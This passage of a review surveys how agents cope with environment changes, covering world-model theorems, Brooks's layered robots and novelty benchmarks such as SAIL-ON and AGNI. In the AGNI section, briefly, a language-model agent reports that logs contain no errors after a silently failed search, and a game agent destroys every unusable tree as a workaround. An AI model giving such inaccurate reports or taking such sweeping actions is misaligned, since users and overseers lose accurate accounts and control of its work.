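This comparison combines two theorems with different assumptions, since the 2024 theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, so the causal result also covers robots that move things. Their earlier *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a driverless car, which changes the surrounding traffic by taking up space in a lane.

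### Agents that randomise or see only part of the environment

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. Without this assumption, an agent that knows nothing could flip a coin whenever a goal offers two alternatives. It would pick the better one half the time and so achieve at least half the best possible success rate. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't do better than this by randomising alone. If δ is below one half, a randomising agent's choices also determine the transition probabilities, though with a larger possible error. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

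Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it succeeds, possibly without realising that it has. Only the first move, which picks the likelier alternative, requires knowledge. Cifuentes notes that a blind agent could be optimal without knowing its world if the goals referred only to what it observes, and that the result might fail if speed mattered. The extension is therefore weak evidence about robots with poor cameras and limited time.

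Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses a more natural kind of goal for partial observation, namely bets on future observations. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Nayebi also requires only that regret is low on average, not in the worst case. If the event's probability is *m* above or below one half, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its relative loss compared with perfect betting is

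δ = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

For an event that is 80 percent likely, a loss of 3 percent means the agent bets wrongly 4 percent of the time. For an event that is 51 percent likely, it could bet wrongly every time and lose less than 4 percent. To do well, an agent therefore has to know only what makes a noticeable difference on the tasks it faces. When the odds are always even, perfect betting still shows only which outcome the agent considers more likely. Varying the odds reveals the probability itself, as varying *q* did in the Monday example.

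### What memory must hold

An agent that isn't told about a change has to infer it from experience and remember what it inferred. Nayebi proves a simple version of this. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the odds clearly favour one bet after the first and the opposite bet after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must do badly after at least one of them.

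Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They consider two versions of an environment that require different actions in the same state. If an agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory when it reaches that state must differ between the two. How close it must be depends on how much worse the wrong action is and how likely the agent is to reach the state.

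Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the conditions, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The researchers trained each kind of agent eight times.

| Agent | Told whether the controls are swapped? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | 19% |
| Remembers a window of three steps | No | 88% |
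| Recurrent network (learns what to remember), sees positions | No | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own past actions | No | 78% |
| No memory | Yes | 100% |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 78% |

Always pressing "up" would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse than this because contradictory experience in training often left it dithering at the fork. Telling it about the controls solved the problem completely. The recurrent network scored only 78 percent even when told, so its failures probably had more to do with training than with detecting the swap. (Experimenters can use disclosure in the same way on other agents, to separate noticing a change from handling it.)

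Yamin and colleagues also tried to tell from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. They could not do this when the agents first reached the fork, because the corridor contains no information about the swap. After the agents with memory had tried one arm and returned, a simple classifier was right 97 to 100 percent of the time. An agent that faces an unannounced change may therefore need to try something that could fail before it has anything useful to remember. A failed attempt does little harm in ForkWorld, but it could be expensive for an agent that issues refunds.

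### Why the theorems do not favour explicit models

The Monday agent could handle the mixtures with one rule: if the branches are closing early, send the report when *q* is above 0.625. The rule doesn't include the fact that the records are complete 80 percent of the time, but anyone who knows the point values can calculate it from the rule. This is what "knowledge" means in the theorems. It can be in a rule, a huge table of responses or the weights of a neural network, and the agent doesn't need a separate component that makes predictions.

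Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this strengthens the case for architectures with an explicit world model. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means without learning how the environment behaves. The second doesn't follow from the theorem, which applies equally to agents with and without an explicit model. They give separate reasons for preferring explicit models, such as needing less training data and being easier to inspect, but experiments are needed to show how much these advantages matter. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's case against building robots around central world models, but it does rule out a general agent that lacks the information such a model would contain.

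Explicit models can still be useful. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that represents each possible change as an intervention on a causal model. It keeps track of how likely each state and each version of the environment are, so it can plan before it has determined which change occurred. Keeping track of these probabilities is one way to provide the memory that Yamin and colleagues show to be necessary, but it presumably works only for changes that the model can represent.

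*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned world models with and without an explicit causal graph, and its experimental results are mixed. When the models could observe everything and had matching training data, the graph did not directly reduce errors in unfamiliar conditions. It did limit the spread of errors when the models could observe only part of the environment, and it helped when the layout changed. This suggests that the value of an explicit graph depends on the conditions. Both kinds of system were world models, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent needs a separate world model at all.

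### Do the theorems cover impairment?

The theorems cover some kinds of partial failure. Richens and Everitt count the loss of some of the agent's inputs as an intervention, so their theorem covers a dead sensor if the agent knows about it. An external tool can also be modelled as a chance variable in the diagram, and an outage as an intervention on it. But Richens and Everitt exclude interventions on the decision itself, such as a fault that makes a robot turn left when it has chosen to turn right. The memory theorem of Yamin and colleagues does apply to that fault, because ForkWorld's swapped controls are much like it.

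The 2025 theorem and Cifuentes's extensions fit lasting damage poorly because they assume fixed transition probabilities. This assumption allows for a sensor that fails at random 5 percent of the time, of the kind Cifuentes uses as an example, but not for one that works for a while and then fails permanently. The theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a robot breaks an arm and can't repair it.

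Low regret also doesn't imply a high retained share, because regret compares the agent with the best that anyone could do under the new conditions. If the only search tool is down and no other source has the records, an agent that stops and reports this may have zero regret yet complete none of its usual tasks. To complete them it would need a second source of records rather than more knowledge.

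None of the theorems covers damage to the part of the agent that makes decisions. Each one assumes a fixed rule that turns inputs and memories into actions, and derives what that rule must contain. If a fault corrupts the rule, the result is mathematically a different agent, and proofs about the intact agent don't apply to it. Whether the damaged agent still behaves sensibly depends on how its parts are arranged and whether the other parts can work without the broken one, both of which are left out of the theorems by design.

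## Design arguments: layered robots and cognitive architectures

When part of an agent breaks, the other parts can carry on only if they don't depend on the broken one. Rodney Brooks built his robots of the 1980s around this idea. Most mobile robots at the time had control systems with five stages: sensing, turning the sensor data into a model of the world, planning, carrying out the plan and controlling the motors. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* describes these stages as a chain, because each one gets its information from the one before. A builder therefore has to finish every stage before the robot can do anything, and if the planner crashes, the robot gets no new plans even if its sensors and motors still work.

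Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. The lowest layer, level 0, keeps the robot from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds maps and plans routes. Level 7, the last, reasons about how objects behave. Each layer runs from sensing to action, though it may use parts of the layers below. The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly, never changes it again and adds level 1 on top. The lower layers keep running, so a robot that loses its map-making layer should still be able to wander without hitting things. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

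### How one layer overrides another

A layer consists of small modules that send each other messages along fixed wires. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when, for example, a message arrives or a time limit runs out. The modules share no memory, and no central program controls them. A module doesn't confirm that it has received a message, and a new message overwrites an unread one, so messages often get lost.

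Level 0 has six modules:

- Sonar turns echoes into a map of nearby obstacles.
- Feelforce treats each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, and adds up the pushes.
- Runaway orders a retreat when the total push is strong.
- Turn rotates the robot, and then Forward drives it ahead.
- Collide tells Forward to halt if there is something straight ahead.

Level 1 adds two more modules, Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which adjusts that heading to steer around obstacles. For a fixed time after Avoid sends a command to Turn, that command replaces anything Runaway sends. Brooks calls this suppression. Inhibition also lasts for a fixed time, but it blocks a module's output without replacing it. Level 2 uses inhibition to stop the wandering while the robot looks for a corridor to follow.

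The time limits let a lower layer take over after a failure. If Avoid crashes and sends nothing, the last suppression expires and Runaway's commands reach Turn again, without any part of the robot having to detect the crash.

### The arithmetic of chains and layers

Suppose each of the five modules in a chain works 95 percent of the time. The chain works only when all five do. If they fail independently of each other, the probability of this is

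0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77 percent. Now suppose another robot has five layers that also work 95 percent of the time and fail independently. Each layer needs all the layers below it, and a layer that fails goes silent.

| What the robot can do | Chain of five modules | Five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Only its lower skills | 0% | 17.6% |
| Nothing | 22.6% | 5.0% |

The layered robot has all its skills no more often than the chain does. The other 23 percent of the time, the chain does nothing, but the layered robot usually keeps some of its skills.

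This advantage depends on the parts failing independently. If all five always failed together, perhaps because they shared a battery, both robots would do everything 95 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. Brooks's first robot was closer to this case than a diagram of its layers suggests. Most of its processing ran on a separate computer linked by radio, and all its working layers relied on the same ring of twelve sonars.

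The advantage also depends on failed layers sending no commands, because a layer that sends wrong commands can override the healthy layers below it. In the worst case, the robot behaves sensibly only when all five layers work, which is again 77 percent of the time.

A layer also consists of more than one module. To retreat from an approaching person, Brooks's robot needs Sonar, Feelforce, Runaway, Turn and Forward to work in sequence. Each of these five modules would have to work 99 percent of the time for the retreat to work 95 percent of the time. The case for layers therefore also requires the bottom modules to be more reliable than a planner or a world model. That is plausible for modules this small, but Brooks did not measure their reliability.

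### Demonstrations with and without broken parts

In the 1985 version of *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks showed the design only in simulation. For the 1986 version he also ran a physical robot, which wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though he notes that the moving obstacles were "careful to move slowly". The robot could recover from a false sonar reading that gave it a goal behind a wall. It got stuck in front of the wall, but after a few seconds of idleness a level 2 module started searching for a new goal. Brooks reports no tests in which he deliberately disconnected a sensor or disabled a module.

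*New Approaches to Robotics* (Brooks, 1991) describes two later, more ambitious robots. Genghis walked over rough terrain on six legs, controlled by 57 state machines, and Toto recorded landmarks and used them to find its way. Brooks says that explicit experiments were rare in robotics and artificial intelligence, and that researchers built systems to illustrate an idea, usually with no control experiment and very little quantitative data. He accepts that the new robots' performance was also hard to evaluate, and calls for more comparisons.

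*Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, by Brooks's student Cynthia Ferrell, describes tests in which she deliberately caused faults in a robot, a method called fault injection. Hannibal was a six-legged robot about the size of a bread box, with more than 100 sensors and about 1,500 simple processes running at once. While it walked over flat ground with holes and cliffs, Ferrell disconnected the wires of sensors and motors on its left front leg, singly and in combination, and put sensors out of calibration. A motor shaft also broke by itself once.

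Hannibal handled these failures with processes that Ferrell had written for the purpose:

1. One process compares each sensor's readings with a model of how that sensor should behave during a step. Another compares them with the readings of related sensors.
2. Disagreement raises a number called the sensor's "pain" level. Above a threshold, the robot ignores the sensor and relies on the others.
3. If a failure makes the whole leg unusable, the robot stops using it and changes to a slower gait that is stable on the remaining legs.
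4. The pain level falls over time, so the robot occasionally tries the leg again and resumes using it if it works.

The robot recovered from minor sensor failures within one step cycle and from the loss of a leg within two. Ferrell estimates that it could still walk on flat ground after losing both middle legs and 48 less important sensors, but that losing two other legs could stop it.

This is much better evidence than hours of undisturbed wandering, but it also shows a limit of layering. Ferrell points out that a layered controller can survive losing part of itself, but the robot must recognise a dead sensor or motor and compensate for it. The code for this took up about as much space as the code for walking and for rough terrain combined. Ferrell knew of no earlier autonomous robot that could tolerate a sensor or motor failure, even though Brooks had listed this among his requirements.

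### Objections to pure layering

Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture and whose main complaint was that its layers were not really separate. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour could mean redesigning the whole controller. This undercuts the assumption that a builder can finish a layer and not have to change it again.

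Hartley and Pipitone also found that the low level should sometimes override the high level, which is the reverse of what suppression does. If a faulty Avoid keeps sending the robot towards a wall, it suppresses Runaway's command to retreat, even if Runaway is working perfectly. The architecture itself does not protect safety functions from the layers above. The halt signal from Collide takes a different route and should still stop the robot, but only because Brooks happened not to let level 1 suppress it.

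The architecture protects simple skills from failures in complicated ones, but not the other way round. Level 1 needs the bottom layer's Feelforce module to steer around obstacles and its Turn and Forward modules to move at all. If one of these modules fails, the layers above can't replace it.

A third problem is that a robot that reacts only to its current readings has no memory. It can collide with a wall it detected a moment earlier, because sonar sometimes bounces off a smooth surface at an angle and the robot stops detecting the wall. The right action can also depend on what the robot has already done, even when the readings are similar. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp add that reactive robots could not easily direct their reactions toward several long-range goals.

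Gat's main example is Herbert, a layered robot meant to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. There is no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, did a similar job with small objects in many dozens of trials without failing. Their upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their output. Gat admits the comparison is not quite fair, because Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Tooth and Rocky III were also inflexible, since changing their task meant rewriting their program.

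### Three-layer architectures

Around 1990, at least three groups independently arrived at a similar solution: they kept the fast reactions, brought back the planner and put a third component between the two. Gat explains the division by what each component has to store. A stored plan or map is useful only as long as it matches the world. If one step of a plan goes wrong and the robot continues, it will do the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop. But a robot that stores nothing has no record of a wall once its sensors stop detecting it.

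Gat's own robot Alfred shows how the three components share the work.

| Component | What it stores | What it did in Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing, and only briefly | Followed walls, slowed down near obstacles and stopped before hitting them |
| Sequencer | What has happened so far | Chose which behaviour to run and kept track of the turns made along a wall |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future, such as plans | Matched those turns to a map and planned routes |

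The upper components choose the controller's behaviours and set their parameters. In Alfred, a safety routine in the controller ran all the time, whichever behaviour the sequencer had chosen. A bad command from the upper components could send the robot the wrong way, but the routine would still stop it when its sonars detected an obstacle close ahead. This deals with much of the override problem.

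Gat also wanted the controller's algorithms to "fail cognizantly", that is, to detect when they have not done their job. Designing an algorithm that never fails is impossible on a real robot, but one that reliably detects its failures lets the sequencer try something else. Alfred's wall-following code ignored any sonar reading that suddenly put the wall much farther away and steered by the heading from the last good reading. If the robot travelled two metres without a good reading, it stopped. A file-saving tool for the Monday agent could follow the same principle by checking that the report is in the folder and returning an error if it isn't.

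Alfred came second in one event of a 1993 robot contest, in which it had to leave a room through a door that could be in any of three places. It tried each place in turn. This required flexible behaviour, but the programmer knew the three places in advance, so the event did not test how the robot handled an unannounced change. Alfred was the only robot to complete the other event, in which it had to work out its position in a maze, search for a coffeepot and deliver it. It had no sensor for coffeepots, so somebody told it when one was nearby. One person wrote the contest code in three days. Gat reports no injected failures.

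More than one of the three components can fail at once. Alfred's sequencer and deliberator ran on the same laptop, while its controller ran on another computer. If the laptop had failed, the safety routine would presumably have kept running, but nothing would have chosen the robot's next behaviour.

### Robustness as a criterion for cognitive architectures

While roboticists were designing these architectures for moving machines, psychologists and computer scientists were working on cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind. A cognitive architecture specifies what types of memory an agent has and how it makes decisions and learns. A designer then adds knowledge for particular tasks. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, thought researchers were concentrating on narrow questions and losing sight of how a whole mind works. In 1980 and 1990, he listed 13 requirements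 for any theory of human cognition. One is to "behave robustly in the face of error, the unexpected, and the unknown".

In 2003, two developers of ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, reduced Newell's lists to 12 criteria and called the result the Newell test. They used it to grade ACT-R and classical connectionism, a family of theories based on simple neural networks. The possible grades were "worst", "worse", "mixed", "better" and "best".

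| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time operation | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Use of vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| **Robustness to error and the unexpected** | **Mixed** | **Better** |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
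| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Match with the brain | Best | Worse |

The robustness grade rates whether a theory can produce agents that successfully live in changing environments. An ordinary laboratory experiment is admittedly a poor test of how a system copes with the unexpected, and the recommended alternative is to put agents in environments that the experimenter does not control. The example given is Soar, Newell's own architecture, which simulated pilots in an air force exercise with 5,000 agents, some of them human.

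These grades are weak evidence that ACT-R is more robust, because they are judgements rather than success rates, and the judges had developed one of the two theories. The criterion also mixes different abilities, such as recovering from one's own mistakes and adapting to changes in the world, and its grading question doesn't cover losing a memory or a sensor. The criterion's main contribution was to make robustness something a general theory of the mind has to explain.

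By 2009, researchers had proposed criteria that are easier to measure. Reactivity is how quickly an agent responds to an unexpected event, or how likely it is to respond in a given cycle. Persistence is how far it keeps pursuing its goals despite changes. An agent needs both, because one that reacts to every small change may never finish anything. For long missions, such as a simulated expedition to another planet, testers can measure how long an agent lasts on average before it fails or stops acting. They can also count how often it asks for help and relate this to how much it knows. These measures resemble the sensible behaviours and mistakes described earlier. However, the same researchers thought that the field still needed environments and experimental methods for comparing architectures properly.

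### Robots that investigate their own failures

An agent that detects a problem may still not know its cause. If a camera picture goes dark, the camera may be broken, something may be covering the lens, or the lights may be off. *Classifying and Recovering from Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (1996) treats all of these as sensing failures, along with software errors and mistaken expectations. Its method generates possible explanations and tests them by acting. For example, a robot with a dark picture could turn around. If the picture comes back, the camera is not broken. The method worked in a demonstration on a robot that navigated by landmarks.

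Later researchers built the same idea into autonomous robots for open-ended environments. When something goes wrong, the robot forms hypotheses about the fault. It tests them by inspecting its own software or by acting in the world, and picks the most sensible remedy. In demonstrations, the robot could deal completely with a covered sensor but could only partly compensate for some other faults. The demonstrations also included several faults at once.

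By 2021, a cognitive robotic architecture had general mechanisms for detecting and handling perturbations, which are sudden changes that interfere with a task. Because these mechanisms do not depend on the task, a designer does not have to write new handlers for each job. Experiments with a team of robots compared ways of responding to perturbations, and the results favoured handling them explicitly. Comparing strategies within one architecture goes further than a single demonstration, but it does not show whether another architecture with equally good detection would do as well.

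### What a working robot can prove

Some conclusions follow from a design without any experiment. If every motor command has to pass through the planner, the motors get no commands when the planner fails. But a diagram does not show how often planners fail, whether broken parts stop sending signals or send wrong ones, or how often several parts fail together. The 77 percent calculation depends on all of these facts, and the early papers on layered robots don't report them.

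Hannibal, a robot made of simple layered processes with no central planner, can lose the use of a leg and keep walking. This shows that such robustness is possible without a central planner, but not that the layers were responsible for it. Hannibal also had overlapping sensors and a great deal of code for detecting faults, and a robot built around a planner could have had both. Contest results are even harder to interpret, because the competing robots can differ in their sensors, bodies and programmers as well as in their architectures.

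A long run without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Tooth completed 60 trials in a row, a robot that fails one time in 20 would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Unless somebody changed the surroundings or broke a part, those trials measured Tooth's baseline success, not its robustness. To credit the architecture, an experimenter has to compare agents that have the same equipment, knowledge and faults and differ only in how their parts are connected.

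## Experiments that change the agent's environment

In an experiment on novelty, one group should build the agent and another should change the environment, because designers who know what will change can prepare the agent for it. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme that divided the work this way, called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), some teams produced changes to simulated worlds, and others built agents that had to detect each change, work out what it was and carry on.

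### SAIL-ON's changes, trials and measures

A working group sorted the possible changes into eight levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies these levels to a simulated mission in which an agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | A town nearby that the jet must not hit |
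| Agents | Other actors or their abilities | Missiles with a longer range |
| Actions | What other actors can do | Launchers that can move |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | A sensor that sends the jet no data |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | A sensor that sends the jet false data |
| Rules | Limits on everything | A delay on every order to fire |
| Goals | What other actors want | A launcher that hunts the jet instead of guarding the store |
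| Events | Changes that no actor causes | An enemy jet that appears halfway through |

The teams also graded changes as easy, medium or hard, because a higher level is not necessarily harder to handle. The two sensor examples are really impairments of the agent, because part of its own data feed fails.

When the missiles' range increases, the agent in this mission doesn't detect the change. It keeps sending aircraft along the same route, and the launchers keep shooting them down. Chadwick and colleagues score a mission 1 if the jet destroys the store, 0 if the agent loses aircraft and 0.5 if it aborts. Stopping safely therefore earns half the credit, whereas most of the experiments below give no credit for it.

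A SAIL-ON trial is a long series of similar tasks. The early ones are normal. At some point the evaluators make one change without telling the agent, and the change stays in place until the end. They then measure three things:

- Detection is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and raises no false alarm before.
- Delay is the number of changed tasks that pass before the report.
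- Performance afterwards is the agent's score after the change, divided by a standard agent's score before it.

Performance afterwards differs from the retained share because it divides the agent's score after the change by the standard agent's normal score, not by the agent's own. Suppose the standard agent wins 50 percent of normal games. An agent whose win rate falls from 80 to 60 percent then scores 120 percent, while one that wins 55 percent both before and after scores 110 percent. The measure therefore increases with general skill as well as robustness.

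A change also has to affect the task. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built a set of tests on the video game Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at targets. They applied eight changes to five kinds of physical task and made sure that no solution could avoid the change. Detecting a change is then easy, because an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working, so they concentrated on adaptation. People did far better than the 11 agents tested. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse after a change, and the agents that adapted usually did so more slowly than people.

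### The Monopoly agent

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly-playing agent that came first on most measures in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation. The agent played against three standard opponents in trials of 100 games.

The agent looks only one move ahead. It rejects moves that risk bankruptcy, then estimates the value of the position after each remaining move. The estimate adds up the value of the agent's property, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short and long term, and its prospects of completing a colour set. The agent updates the quantities in this formula, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, from what it observes. If a rent changes, the agent can use the new figure at once, without retraining.

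| Type of change | Difficulty | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New classes (CN), such as a new kind of property or action | Easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| | Medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| | Hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| New attributes (AN), such as different rents | Easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| | Medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
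| | Hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| New representations (RN), such as a reordered board | Easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| | Medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| | Hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent beat its best rival in every row except CN-hard. On CN-hard it won 28.9 percent of games, barely more than the 25 percent that four equal players would each win. Its retained share was 38 percent, compared with 68 percent for the rival if the same team produced both of the rival's figures.

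Failure to notice the change doesn't explain this result. On CN-hard, the agent detected the change in 48 percent of trials, twice the rate of the best rival, and still won fewer games. On a moderately altered board, it detected the change in only 32 percent of trials but won slightly more games than before. A more likely explanation is that the formula can account for a new rent but has no term for a new kind of property or action. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check this explanation because the evaluators kept the changes secret.

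### An architecture that tests its own predictions

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture designed for more kinds of change. The agent has to make a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft by mining, trading and collecting rubber from trees while a rival competes for the same materials.

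The agent plans with a list of known actions, the conditions each one requires and the effects that should follow. It checks the conditions before it acts and the effects afterwards, and treats any mismatch as novelty. It can also flag unlikely actions by other characters, using a neural network trained on how they normally behave. It uses another network to detect unfamiliar things in its view.

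If an action stops working, the agent can respond in five ways:

1. It corrects its description of the action and makes a new plan.
2. It repeats the action, in case the failure was transient.
3. It tries the action under extra conditions, such as holding a tool before breaking a tree.
4. It tries other actions on the same object, or the same action on similar objects.
5. It learns a new way to produce the missing effect by trial and error.

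The evaluation used 288 changes, 216 of which the developers knew in advance. Each change had three trials of 50 tasks, and each trial began with 5 to 20 normal tasks.

| Version of the agent | Correct detection | False alarms | Goals achieved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic parts only | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With the model of other characters | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With trial-and-error learning | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
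| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version with both additions was the best at detecting changes and the worst at making pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the two additions. The agent's experiments alter the world, and other characters respond. The model of those characters then detects further novelties, which the agent stops to explore. They ran each version only once, so the differences of a few points may be partly chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that every added safeguard helps.

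Here too, better detection did not always come with better adaptation. After changes to what other characters do, the symbolic version achieved 94.4 percent of its goals but correctly detected only 61.1 percent of the changes. After changes to relations, such as traders appearing in different places, it detected 96.3 percent of the changes but achieved only 48.4 percent of its goals. It sometimes adapted by luck. For example, when the rival began to mine diamonds first, the agent did well because its planner happened to put diamonds first too.

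Trial-and-error learning helped most with four changes that Goel and colleagues designed to defeat the symbolic methods, raising success rates from 0–5 percent to 10–59 percent. In one case, after the evaluators introduced birch trees that gave no rubber, the agent learned to destroy every birch so that its planner could only choose oaks. This is harmless in a game, but a similar workaround by a software agent, such as deleting every file it couldn't read, would be harmful.

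Goel and colleagues compared versions of their own agent and also tested an ordinary planner that had no means of handling novelty. The planner's scores were within 15 percent of their agent's before the environment changed and fell substantially afterwards, though they don't give the later figures. This is evidence that handling novelty explicitly helps, but it doesn't show that their architecture does so better than another would. Their agent also received a ready-made description of the objects around it, which a robot would have to work out from its cameras.

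### AGNI: breaking an assumption behind a successful run

A language-model agent has no list of actions and conditions for a tester to alter. It can solve a task in many ways, so an arbitrary change might be irrelevant to its method or might make the task impossible. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, deal with both problems in a system called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which they published in September 2026. It makes altered versions of terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does all the work that requires a language model:

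1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reviews the attempts and lists assumptions that the instructions don't guarantee, for example that a folder is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption. They can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do or how the environment responds.
4. It makes a change and writes a new reference solution. The new solution has to pass the original test, and the old solution has to fail it.
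5. It attempts the changed task eight times without being told about the change. At least one attempt must succeed. Every success must show a real adaptation, and no attempt may show cheating.

In one pair of tasks, the agent must count the errors and warnings in log files. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, with an extra zero byte between letters, so a standard search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right answer. In another, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and failed silently, reporting that the logs contained no errors.

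Singh and colleagues tested seven models in the same scaffold on 345 pairs of tasks, with five attempts per task. Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent on TB-Lite and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. The models therefore kept about 63, 59 and 71 percent of the original average success rate, respectively. Results on Endless Terminals varied considerably between models.

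| Model | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Retained share | Runs that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 28.1% |

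GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the familiar tasks but about 12 points lower on the changed ones. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed. Even so, scores on the familiar tasks were again a good rough predictor of scores on the changed ones, with a correlation of about 0.92.

### From noticing a change to revising the plan

To separate failing to notice a change from failing to handle it, Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with instructions that stated the change but not how to respond. This recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the lost success, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, as it did for the agent without memory in the ForkWorld grid. The rest came from difficulty completing the task even with that knowledge.

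Even in cases of "not knowing", the agent usually noticed something odd. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in almost the same share of runs.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20's largest drop came between recognising a problem and diagnosing it. The weaker models were generally more likely to retry a failed command or stop right after an unsuccessful step. Diagnosis also seems to matter for models that change their approach. GPT-5.5 completed 96 percent of the tasks when it diagnosed the problem before revising its method, and 68 percent when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64 and 20 percent.

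These stages are less certain than the success rates. GPT-5.5 assigned them by reading each run, and it was told what had changed and whether the run had passed. The undiagnosed problems may also have been harder.

More reasoning often improved success on changed tasks, but not always. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6's success rate was highest at medium effort, at 74.7 percent, and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

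### Training on familiar and changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Another, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Retained share |
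|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
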